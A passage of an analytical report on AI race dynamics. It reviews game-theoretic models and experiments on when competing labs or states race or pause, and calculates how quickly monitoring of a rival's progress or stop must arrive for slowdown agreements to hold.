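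Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, a newsletter on AI research, concluded from these results that a slowdown needs both trust and transparency, and compared it to nuclear arms control and the maxim "trust, but verify". That fits when one firm stops first, but it fits less well when firms agree on a stopping date, because the chance to verify then tempts them to break their word. Fudenberg and Koh describe trust and detection speed as complements in some regions and substitutes in others. Firms lack evidence of what a rival would do if they stopped, and faster news of a stop can provide it only after one firm has taken the risk of stopping.

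### Learning how far along a rival is

Both firms in the stopping game advance at the same speed, so each knows the capability of any rival still in the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) is an early formal model of an AI race in which teams may lack this knowledge. The paper found that giving teams this knowledge can raise the risk of disaster.

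Each team in the model has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

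A working AI is worth 1 to the team that wins and 1 − e to each of the others, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

If two teams know each other's capabilities, the size of the gap decides how safe the leader can afford to be. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The other team can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth less than s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. It has no reason to challenge the leader as long as

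s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the level of enmity, or full safety if Δ is larger than e. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.1, the chance of disaster is 90%, however capable both teams are.

When two teams each know only their own capability and enmity is 1, each sets its safety at half its capability, reaching full safety at a capability of 2. Strong teams expect to win even if they are careful, so only weak teams take large risks. The winner is therefore dangerous only when both teams are weak.

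The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to two teams.

| Enmity and highest capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, µ = 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When capabilities vary widely, two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak, so it is safer if they don't know about each other. When enmity is milder and capabilities vary little, it is safer if they do know, because weak teams are common and it helps if a team can see that it has no realistic chance of winning.

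Total ignorance is safest in all three rows, because a team that doesn't know its own capability can't tell when cutting safety would benefit it. This result has little practical use, since a real lab can't forget what it knows about its own models. The relevant comparison for monitoring is between the last two columns.

### When knowing the gap calms a race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, so that the smallest advantage decides everything. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption for a race between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, state 1 wins with probability

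e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where e is now the constant 2.718 and m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 0, each state has an even chance whatever it does. As m grows, small differences in performance matter more.

In the paper's main example, capabilities run from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9. Public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer than private knowledge when m, which sets how strongly a performance lead affects the chance of winning, is below about 6, and more dangerous when m is above that. At m = 6, a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins 95%, so a close rival can gain a good deal by cutting safety slightly. As m falls below 6, that gain shrinks quickly, and states that know they are close respond to the change more strongly than states that don't know.

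The size of the effect matters as much as its direction. When m grows without limit, the model becomes the one that Armstrong and colleagues studied. Their formulas give a chance of disaster of about 49.5% in this example with either kind of knowledge, so openness does almost no harm here when decisiveness is extreme. But if capabilities ranged up to 3, openness would raise the risk from 13% to 27%. The crossover at 6 therefore does not by itself show that openness is very harmful in decisive races.

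It isn't clear where AI falls on this scale. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, because developers then understand how extra effort turns into success. That fits labs scaling up a known method better than labs searching for a new one. They also expect competitors to see a race as more decisive as the goal gets closer. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and it spent heavily to build one first. If AI followed this pattern, openness about capabilities would go from most useful early in the race to most dangerous near its end.

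Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases, one for each combination of public or private knowledge and a small or large gap. The best documented is the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States quickly built up its missile force, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. This case is a strong argument for better information, because a false belief about a rival's progress had driven the race.

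What happened next fits the model less well. The United States had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it knew it was well ahead. Under the model, a large and publicly known gap should have calmed the race.

Sputnik shows the opposite danger. The Soviet Union launched it publicly in October 1957, and the United States, which had not been hurrying, launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, assembled its first nuclear weapon secretly in 1979 and had built five more by 1990 without prompting its rivals to follow. With only one case of each, we can tell that both responses can happen, but not which is more common.

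### Warnings that rivals doubt, and warnings they believe

A lab may also reveal how dangerous its technology has become. This could help rivals agree on when to stop, but only if they believe the lab. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it restricted access to the model so that defenders could fix them. OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing" (Ding, 2026, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*).

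*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) considers two competing labs, each with a private system that warns of danger. Each lab decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab gains if its rival slows down, so the rival may suspect that the evidence exaggerates the risk. Both labs also fear losing ground, so they demand very strong evidence before they act, and even a compelling warning can fail to produce a joint response. If a lab publishes only its most alarming results, its rival learns to distrust everything it shares.

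In this model, a warning is most credible when the rival can almost verify the evidence itself. Such a rival is probably also close in capability, and in the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, close rivals are the most likely to cut safety once they know how close they are. The competitors most able to believe a lab's warning may therefore also have the most to gain by speeding up.

Ding finds that a warning can backfire even when the rival believes it. A lab decides whether to publish verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. Publishing lets defenders reduce the chance of an accident that would hurt both the lab and its rival. Showing that the danger is real also gives the rival a reason to be cautious. But advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so the rival infers that the lab is probably ahead and may speed up if it can still catch up.

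Advanced labs lose the most when a rival speeds up to catch them, so they withhold warnings more often than less advanced labs do. The rival knows this and treats a published warning as weaker evidence of progress than a randomly chosen finding. In equilibrium, the rival may accelerate after only some warnings.

Rewarding labs for publishing warnings can make a rival accelerate more often, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 60% of labs with dangerous findings are advanced, and the rival accelerates only if it thinks the lab is at least 50% likely to be advanced. If the rival accelerates, an advanced lab's payoff falls by 2 and any other lab's falls by 1. Preparing a warning also lowers a lab's payoff, by an amount equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 5. If publishing brings the lab a benefit of 1, Ding's formulas imply that labs publish 12% of their findings and the rival accelerates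 after a quarter of those warnings. If a subsidy raises the benefit to 2, labs publish 24% and the rival accelerates after half. The subsidy therefore doubles the number of warnings and quadruples the number of accelerations.

Half of the published warnings come from advanced labs in both cases, so an outside observer could not tell from the warnings' quality or origin that the race has become more intense.

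Voluntary warnings still reduce the risk of an accident if a lab's only reason to publish is to reduce that risk. The lab bears the cost of preparing the warning and suffers from both the chase and any accident it causes, so it will publish only if defenders lower the risk by more than the chase raises it. A subsidy removes this safeguard because a lab may then publish for the money. According to Ding, some subsidy still lowers accident risk when a lab has little to lose from an accident, but beyond a certain limit the subsidy does harm.

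There is some evidence that labs respond to news of a competitor's progress. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The effect of Anthropic's announcement is harder to establish. OpenAI expanded its programme of trusted access to cybersecurity tools shortly afterwards, but the programme had been running since February. Anthropic had also published benchmark results with its warning, so readers could learn about the model's capability without inferring anything from the warning.

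### How people respond to a rival they can watch

These models assume that competitors calculate their best response. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants online and had each play a company developing a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps, and Unsafe also paid more in that round. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the race lasted nine rounds on average.

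The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before the experiment, and the data supported neither. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%, and a separate test of their attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers later added the 10% treatment to produce a clearer contrast.

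The payoffs may explain why the level of risk mattered so little. If both players always choose Safe in a nine-round race, each expects 59 points. If one player instead chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and expects about 99 points. This holds even at a maximum risk of 90%, because one Unsafe round in nine brings only a 10% chance of a setback. A tiny lead is enough to win, as in the most decisive version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

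An exploratory analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from every round after the first. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

The effect of position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%, so players who were behind took more risks. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first-round choice. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate reverses, with each step of lead raising the odds by about 19%. Falling behind seems to encourage some players to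 take risks, while others who are already taking risks seem to continue when they are ahead.

The experiment provides little direct evidence about monitoring, because all players could always see their opponent's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and position. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore can't tell whether players would have been safer if they had seen less, or seen it later. Players also couldn't stop the race, and each risked only their own earnings, so they couldn't cause a disaster that hurt their opponent. The link between one player's choice and the next doesn't prove that the first caused the second, because both depend on what happened earlier in the race.

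The experiment suggests that people copy the moves they see. Players tended to play Unsafe after seeing an opponent do so, and they became more likely to switch to Safe after an opponent had played Safe. Hiding the opponent's moves might have stopped risky behaviour from spreading, but it would also have removed any way of rewarding restraint. An experiment that varied the delay before players saw each other's moves could test which effect is stronger.

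### Why the cap can still hold

In Fudenberg and Koh's theorem, firms learn that a rival has stopped for good. The news arrives after the ceiling, when any firm that learns of the stop wants to stop too. In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, firms learn about capability while they are still deciding how much safety to give up. Firms in those models cannot stop or respond to a rival's stop. Faster news of a stop can therefore shorten a race even if news of a rival's progress would make it more dangerous.

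In practice, monitoring may provide both kinds of news. An inspector who confirms that a lab has stopped training will probably also see how good its last model was. If the inspector published that, a competitor could learn that it was close enough to catch up. Reporting only that the lab had stopped would avoid most of this danger, though the date of the stop would still give some indication of how far the lab had got.

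Doubt about whether a rival would ever stop is a more serious problem, because the cap applies to the expected overshoot. If there is even a 1% chance that a firm will never stop, the frontier advances forever in at least 1% of cases, so the expected overshoot is infinite at any detection rate. The theorem avoids this by assuming that neither firm has any doubts about the other.

A weaker guarantee remains when each firm is nearly certain that its rival is willing to stop. Suppose each firm in the constant-hazard example thinks there is a 99% chance its rival is willing, and news of a stop takes a week on average to arrive. If both are willing, the chance that they race forever is at most about one in four million, by Fudenberg and Koh's bound. If the 99% is accurate, there is about a 2% chance that at least one firm isn't willing, and faster detection would not reduce it.

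## How long a lag can an agreement to slow down survive?

In the stopping game, a firm that stops can never start again. A rival can therefore rely on a stop once it learns of it, but the stopped firm cannot punish a rival that continues. Under the slowdown that lab leaders endorsed in September 2026, by contrast, any lab could speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh study this case in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can hold each other to a slower pace by threatening to race. The threat deters cheating only if rivals detect the cheating before the cheater has benefited from it.

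### A race that can slow down and speed up

Two firms each choose a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Safety, which represents the level of technology that alignment research and public institutions can cope with, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1 that neither firm controls. If g is 0.5, safety advances as far in a year as a racing firm's technology does in half a year.

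A disaster can happen only while the frontier is ahead of safety. As the gap widens, the hazard rate may rise but never falls. If the firms pause while the frontier is ahead, the danger lasts until safety catches up. Development itself costs nothing, and profits have the exponential form used in earlier examples, with an own-scaling gain of α and erosion of β.

Firms that pace each other develop at speed g, exactly level with safety. They face no danger, and their profits grow at the rate g(α − β). If each earns 1 a year today, pacing forever is worth

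P = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

If they race forever and the hazard is a constant λ whenever the frontier is ahead, each gets

R = 1 / (r − α + β + λ)

Pacing is worth more than racing when λ exceeds (1 − g)(α − β). Each year, racing adds 1 − g more years of technology than pacing does, and each extra year of technology raises both firms' profits by the proportion α − β. This is the rule for the best common stopping date, scaled down by 1 − g because a firm that paces still makes some progress.

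When the hazard varies with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, the constant rate that would give racing from the safety threshold the same value as the varying hazard does.

### Three levels of danger

Theorem 1 of the paper compares two plans. Under the racing plan, both firms always develop at full speed. Under the pacing plan, the firms stay at the safety threshold while they are level. If one gets ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader decides whether to wait. Each plan depends only on the current positions of the firms and of safety, not on how they got there. Suppose both firms can see each other's progress immediately.

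- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

At low hazards, either firm can get at least the race value R by racing, whatever its rival does. Since R exceeds P, no promise or threat could keep both firms pacing.

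The upper limit comes from the choice facing a firm with a small lead at the safety threshold. If it paces for a short time dt, it avoids a hazard of λ·dt but gives up a proportion α(1 − g)·dt of its future profit. Above the limit, pacing is worthwhile even if the rival never slows down, so always racing is no longer the firm's best plan. A firm level with a racing rival can't avoid the hazard this way, because the rival would advance the frontier anyway.

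The middle range matters most for monitoring. In the stopping game, firms with a hazard between α − β and α were in a prisoner's dilemma. Here, pacing first becomes possible in the corresponding range, because a firm that stops pacing soon faces a rival that is racing too. The option to resume development can therefore prevent some of the overshoot past the best common stopping date that remained in the stopping game even with perfect monitoring.

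Pacing is possible in this range but not guaranteed. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down to let its rival catch up. If the rival then paces, both are safe for good, but if it keeps racing, the leader ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. That small loss is enough to make racing the best reply to a rival that always races.

The low range may be wide. An earlier section used a rough figure of 0.35 for α − β, based on a firm whose revenue doubles in a year. If safety advances at half speed, such firms would prefer racing together until the hazard reached 0.175 a year, a 16% annual chance of disaster. The public might want them to slow down long before then, but no amount of monitoring would change the firms' preference.

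Firms also would not always choose pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that if r + λ is less than α, both firms can do better in the middle range by taking turns, so that one races past the safety threshold while the other waits. This result assumes that profits can grow exponentially forever, but it suggests that a voluntary agreement between labs may not be safe.

### What a firm gains by racing unseen

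Fudenberg and Koh then add a deployment lag, L, because labs' internal models can be well ahead of their released ones. A new capability stays hidden for L years. After that it starts to earn profits, can cause a disaster, and becomes visible to the rival.

Suppose both firms are pacing at speed g and one begins to race. Its rival does not detect this for L years and keeps to speed g, so the cheating firm gains 1 − g years of technology on it per year. When the rival finds out, it races too. Both firms then move at full speed, so the cheating firm keeps a lead of L(1 − g) years for as long as the race lasts.

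With a constant hazard, the payoff from cheating is

B(L) = (1 − e^(−aL)) / a + e^(−aL) / b

where

- a = r − α + gβ + λ
- b = r − α + β + λ

These are the rates at which the cheat's expected, discounted profits shrink before and after the rival responds. If a is negative, those profits grow while the rival is still pacing. The formula includes only the profits that today's choice can still affect, which start when today's technology is released.

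B(L) rises with the lag L. At L = 0 it equals the race value R, because the rival responds at once. Proposition 4 states the consequences.

At hazards below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing fails at any lag, because the firms would rather race even without one. In the middle range, it is an equilibrium only if L is no longer than L*, the lag at which B(L*) = P. From (1 − g)α upwards, it is an equilibrium at every lag, since racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile even against a rival that would never find out. (If the hazard varies with distance, the middle case also requires its highest value to stay below (1 − g)α.)

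To find L*, rewrite the payoff from cheating as

B(L) = 1/a + e^(−aL) · (1/b − 1/a)

Setting this equal to P and solving for the lag gives

L* = −(1/a) · ln[ b((1 − g)α − λ) / (β(1 − g)(r − g(α − β))) ]

Fudenberg and Koh prove in Proposition 4 that joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, even when the lag is short enough and the hazard high enough to sustain pacing. Theorem 1 rules out the racing plan at high hazards, but Proposition 4 uses a weaker test, Nash equilibrium, which checks only that neither firm would gain by changing its plan at the start. The firms start level, so neither can reduce the danger by slowing down alone. A leader would want to pace, but neither firm takes the lead when both follow the racing plan.

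A weak test could also accept agreements that rest on a threat to race that a firm wouldn't carry out. In the middle range the threat is credible, because a firm that discovers cheating wants to race whatever it believes about its rival's hidden progress.

### The longest tolerable lag in years

The figures below apply the formula to two firms competing fiercely in a slowly growing market. A year of full-speed progress by one firm raises its own profit at a continuous rate of 1, which multiplies it by 2.7, and the same progress by its rival lowers it at a rate of 0.95. If both race, each firm's profit grows by only about 5% a year. The discount rate is 0.1 and safety advances at half speed, so pacing forever is worth 13.3 to a firm that now earns 1 a year.

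At a hazard of 0.05 a year, a = −0.375 and b = 0.1. The expression in square brackets is 0.045/0.0356 = 1.263, and its logarithm is 0.234, so L* = 0.234/0.375 = 0.62 years.

| Hazard rate per year | Value of racing forever | Longest lag at which pacing survives | Lead from cheating for that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 14.3 | none | – |
| 0.03 | 12.5 | 50 days | 25 days |
| 0.05 | 10 | 7.5 months | 3.7 months |
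| 0.1 | 6.7 | 19 months | 10 months |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 5.4 years | 2.7 years |
| 0.5 or more | 1.8 or less | any | – |

Greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain, as it does in the stopping game. Here, the danger makes the race that follows detection a harsher punishment. It also makes the lead less valuable, since the firm may not survive to benefit from it.

Even a lead of a few months lasts for the rest of the race. With the 3.7-month lead in the third row, the cheat earns about 34% more than it would in a level race, and its rival earns about 27% less.

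The longest lag also depends heavily on how fast safety advances. At a hazard of 0.05, it is 69 days if safety advances at a quarter of full speed and 26 months if it advances at three quarters. Faster safety work lets pacing firms make more progress and leaves a cheat less room to pull ahead. Doubling the discount rate to 0.2 cuts the longest lag from 7.5 months to 3.5, because the punishment comes later than the gain. If both α and β were half as large, the longest lag would be about 20 months.

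In the stopping game, the overshoot shrinks steadily as news gets faster, so each improvement in detection adds some safety. An agreement to slow down, by contrast, can survive only if the lag is below a threshold. At a hazard of 0.05, the firms race whether the lag is two years or one, and the chance of disaster within ten years is 39% in either case. At the same hazard, cutting the lag from eight months to seven makes possible an agreement that removes the danger altogether. Cutting it further, to a day, adds only a margin for error.

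That margin could matter because nobody knows the hazard exactly. If the firms lowered their estimate from 0.05 to 0.03, an agreement built around a six-month lag would fail. Monitoring therefore has to be fast enough to sustain the agreement at the lowest estimate the firms might come to hold. If that estimate is below 0.025, no monitoring is fast enough.

A short lag also gives a weaker guarantee than the cap on overshoot, which holds in every equilibrium once detection is fast enough. A lag below L* allows firms to pace but doesn't stop them from racing. Fudenberg and Koh do bound the chance of disaster in every equilibrium for firms that see each other's progress immediately. A firm can always secure the race value by racing. It may secure more by pausing and leaving the frontier to its rival, which also stands to lose everything in a disaster and so has a reason to be careful. Repeating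 this argument raises what each firm can count on, and rules out paths so dangerous that the firms would get less. But the result requires a discount rate above α and safety that advances at more than half speed. In the example, firms would have to discount the future at more than 100% a year.

The model also assumes that a hidden system is harmless until its release. This fits poorly with one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples of disaster in the stopping game, an AI that improves itself until people lose control of it. A lab could cause that disaster with a system it had never released, and a long lag would then be worse than these figures suggest.

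The lag in the calculation is the time a rival takes to find out about a new capability, not the time a product takes to reach the market. If outside evaluators working inside the labs revealed new capabilities after a month, the lag would be one month even if release took a year.

### When slower reports help

Economists have long studied how delayed information affects cooperation in repeated games, where the same players face the same choice every round. A player cooperates today because the others would punish it later if it didn't.

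*Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) shows that this kind of cooperation can survive delays. Suppose the players choose once a month and news of each choice takes up to eleven months to arrive. They can run twelve separate agreements, one for each month of the year. What they do in January depends only on what happened in earlier Januaries, which everyone has heard about by then. Each agreement works as if there were no delay, except that its rounds are a year apart.

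The players therefore need more patience. If cooperation without delays requires the next round to be worth at least half as much as the current one, players with a discount rate of 10% a year could tolerate a lag of almost seven years. Fudenberg and colleagues extend the result to lags with no upper limit and to news that may never arrive. Their extension requires either that there are only two players, who get almost perfect information when news does arrive, or that players can talk to each other.

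Patience does less to sustain an agreement in an AI race than in an ordinary repeated game, where a player that cheats gains for one round and everyone then starts the next round level. In the pacing game, a firm that cheats keeps its lead, and a disaster ends all future rounds. At a hazard of 0.05, lowering the discount rate from 10% towards 5%, the limit that the model allows, lengthens the longest lag an agreement can survive only from 7.5 months to 18.

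Information can be unreliable as well as late. In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991) find that when monitoring is imperfect and the interest rate is low, faster reporting reduces the possibilities for cooperation. With perfect monitoring, faster reporting instead has the same effect as greater patience.

In a made-up example, a monitor checks a lab every week and raises an alarm in 5% of weeks when the lab is keeping its word and in 50% of weeks when it is cheating. If one alarm were enough to restart the race, an honest lab would have only a 7% chance of getting through a year. It would be better to count alarms over twelve weeks and restart the race only if there are at least four. In each twelve-week period, false alarms would then restart the race on an honest lab about 0.2% of the time, and a lab that cheats throughout would be caught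 93% of the time.

This works only if the lab doesn't see the running count. A lab that knows it has had no alarms in nine weeks can cheat for the last three without risk, since even three alarms would leave it below the limit. An honest lab would be in that position 63% of the time. If the monitor reports only at the end of the twelve weeks, the lab can never be sure it is safe to cheat.

The pacing game limits how far apart reports can be. A twelve-week reporting cycle would fit if the longest tolerable lag were 7.5 months, but not if it were 50 days. False alarms would also be especially harmful in Fudenberg and Koh's agreement, because firms race forever after any departure they observe. Checking often but reporting less often might be a good compromise where the tolerable lag allows it, though the monitor would need a way to report flagrant cheating immediately.

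### Paying a laggard with technology

Some agreements depend less on monitoring because they give their members other reasons to comply. In the working paper *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider two states with unequal knowledge of AI. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older, less advanced one with the laggard, which keeps the gap between them constant. In return, the laggard does no research of its own. The two states race if either breaks the deal.

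Research by either state can cause accidents that hurt both. The states are also competing to be first to develop "transformative AI", a breakthrough that benefits the winner and harms the loser. Under the deal, the leader is certain to get there first and avoids the accidents that the laggard's research would have caused. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research or risking accidents.

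The deal may require a gap of the right size. In one example with high stakes, the deal works if the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard only one behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. A laggard three or more behind poses so little threat that the leader stops sharing. If the stakes in that example are lower, the deal fails at every gap because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share to avoid one.

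Stafford and Trager examine what happens to the deal when one side cannot monitor the other. If the laggard can do research secretly, the leader finds out only when an accident happens or the laggard starts using its discoveries openly. The deal can still hold if the breakthrough is probably far off, or if accidents are likely or very harmful, because secret research is then unlikely to be worth the risk. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two can agree that it will share technology on a fixed schedule, such as one piece every few rounds. The laggard then only has to check whether each delivery arrived. But a leader that has been unlucky in its research may have nothing to deliver, and the deal then collapses even though nobody cheated.

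Paying the laggard in money is sometimes less reliable than sharing technology with it. A laggard that receives only money learns nothing and falls further behind. It may refuse the deal at the outset because it can foresee that the leader will stop paying once it is too weak to race. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to remain a threat, which gives the leader a reason to keep the agreement.

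The deal removes one competitor but doesn't slow the other. In Fudenberg and Koh's games, where the danger depends only on the frontier, the laggard's withdrawal would make nobody safer unless the leader, facing less competition, chose to slow down.

Stafford and Trager's main historical case is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to develop them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Several of those states were close to being able to build a bomb and would not accept the treaty without provisions for sharing technology. Only nine of the roughly 40 states that could build nuclear weapons have them today. Stafford and Trager acknowledge some contrary evidence, since states that received civilian assistance were more likely to pursue weapons. The treaty also requires inspections, so it doesn't show that technology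 sharing can replace monitoring.

### Restraint while the prize is distant

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that choose in every round between a baseline and an accelerated pace. In each round there is a fixed chance that one of them develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for people at most or all economic and military tasks. Until that happens and the game ends, both countries earn smaller returns from ordinary progress. Accelerating makes a country more likely to develop AGI first, but if either country is accelerating when AGI arrives, both suffer harm.

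In a single round, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

where A and B are the payoffs from coming first and second, c is the shared cost, and x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace beats one that accelerates. The left-hand side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. If the cost is larger than this gain, the countries face a coordination problem instead.

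When the game lasts for many rounds, each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does so once. Abraham and colleagues find that this threat can keep both at the baseline pace if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and the countries earn more in the meantime when both hold back. They note that the threat works only if countries can detect cheating, but their model doesn't include a detection lag.

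Adding a lag to their formulas gives another limit on how long a lag the agreement can survive. Suppose that accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by 30 and the shared cost is 10. In each round before AGI arrives, a country earns 5 if both hold back, 3 if both accelerate and 7 if it accelerates alone. If AGI is on average 20 rounds away, the agreement survives as long as a country can cheat for no more than 11 rounds before its rival responds. The limit falls to five rounds if AGI is ten rounds away, and to two rounds if AGI is five rounds away. If AGI is only two rounds away, the agreement fails even when the rival responds in the next round.

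In this example, monitoring that is fast enough early in the race becomes too slow as AGI approaches. In the pacing game, however, greater danger lengthens the lag an agreement can survive. Which effect is stronger would depend on whether the danger or the prize grows faster late in development. Abraham and colleagues also assume that accelerating affects who develops AGI but not when it arrives, so an agreement in their model gives no extra time for safety work.

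*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that these could also create conditions for cooperation.

### When a pause needs no agreement

If the danger is great enough, a state may want to pause whatever its rival does. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how great the danger must be in a game where two states pursuing superintelligence each choose once whether to race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the technology, which would be a catastrophe for both. The harm from this catastrophe, C, is measured in multiples of the value of winning safely.

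Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and small differences in capability matter a great deal. Roussel and colleagues' formulas then give a state that races against a paused rival an 82% chance of winning. If C is below 1.6, each state prefers to race whatever the other does. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to match the other's choice. Above 8.9, each prefers to pause in either case, so it doesn't need to know what its rival is doing.

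Roussel and colleagues leave verification out of their model, but these ranges suggest where it would help. In the middle range, evidence that a rival has paused can determine whether a developer pauses too. Such evidence is useless in the lowest range and unnecessary in the highest. The ranges also depend on the value of winning. If the loser still got 30% of the prize, a mutual pause would become stable at a cost of 0.8 instead of 1.6.

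A state that believed losing control meant human extinction might well put C above 8.9. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions are moving in that direction, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. But those trends don't show how governments weigh a catastrophe against losing to a rival. The model also makes pausing unusually attractive, because when both states pause, one of them still goes on to win without any risk, which a real moratorium wouldn't guarantee.

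The two states' incentives differ when one is ahead. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both pause, it will match a pause by the laggard at any value of C. The laggard will match the leader's pause only if C is at least 3.6, because racing gives it a chance to overtake. Monitoring would then matter most for the laggard, the same state that the leader would compensate with technology in Stafford and Trager's work.

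## How quickly can a rival's progress or stop be detected today?

In the stopping game, a firm waits for news that its rival has stopped. In the real AI industry, monitors mostly see signs that a developer was still at work on some recent date, such as a new data centre, a training run or a model release. No similar event marks the end of development, so outsiders have to infer a stop from the absence of these signs.

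In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a month without news of a stop makes it less likely that a rival has stopped. A month without a release has the opposite effect, but only if the monitor would have noticed continued work.

Today, an agreement to slow down is easier to monitor than a permanent stop. A firm needs to learn that its rival is moving faster than agreed, and the firm can learn this from one unexpectedly strong model.

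### How long must silence last?

Suppose a lab has just released a model, and an observer thinks there is a chance p that it has now stopped for good. Let S(t) be the chance that a lab still at work would go a time t without releasing anything. After a silence of that length, Bayes' rule gives

chance that the lab has stopped = p / (p + (1 − p)·S(t))

If p is 50%, the observer becomes 90% sure when S(t) falls to 1/9.

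How long that takes depends on how often an active lab releases models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists its past evaluations in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Its 2025 reports on successive OpenAI models are dated 27 February (GPT-4.5), 16 April (o3 and o4-mini), 7 August (GPT-5) and 19 November (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max), an average of 88 days apart. Anthropic's pace has been similar, with Claude Opus 4.6 coming out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

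The table uses an average gap of 88 days between releases. In the middle column, releases come at random, so long gaps are fairly common. In the last column, the gaps are more regular, with a standard deviation of half the average.

| Initial chance that the lab has stopped | Silence needed for 90%, random releases | Silence needed for 90%, more regular releases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.4 months | 4.7 months |
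| 10% | 13 months | 7.1 months |

These times are probably too short. A lab that stops development may still have finished models, so it might keep releasing them for months.

A bigger problem is that a lab can keep working without releasing anything. Suppose a lab that is still working has a 5% chance of doing so unseen. If releases are random and the initial odds that the lab has stopped are even, the silence needed for 90% confidence in a stop rises from 6.4 months to about eight. If the chance of unseen work is above one in nine, the observer never becomes 90% sure. Inferring a stop therefore requires nearly complete coverage, while a single source can be enough to show that a lab is still active.

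A firm might act on weaker evidence if the danger is great. In the earlier example with a constant hazard of 1 a year, suppose a firm must choose permanently between stopping and racing, and a rival that hasn't stopped yet never will. The firm is better off stopping if there is at least a 5% chance that its rival has already stopped. At a hazard of 0.6 a year, the threshold rises to 19%. A government certifying that a rival country has kept a treaty would presumably want to be much more certain.

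### How long do new models stay out of sight?

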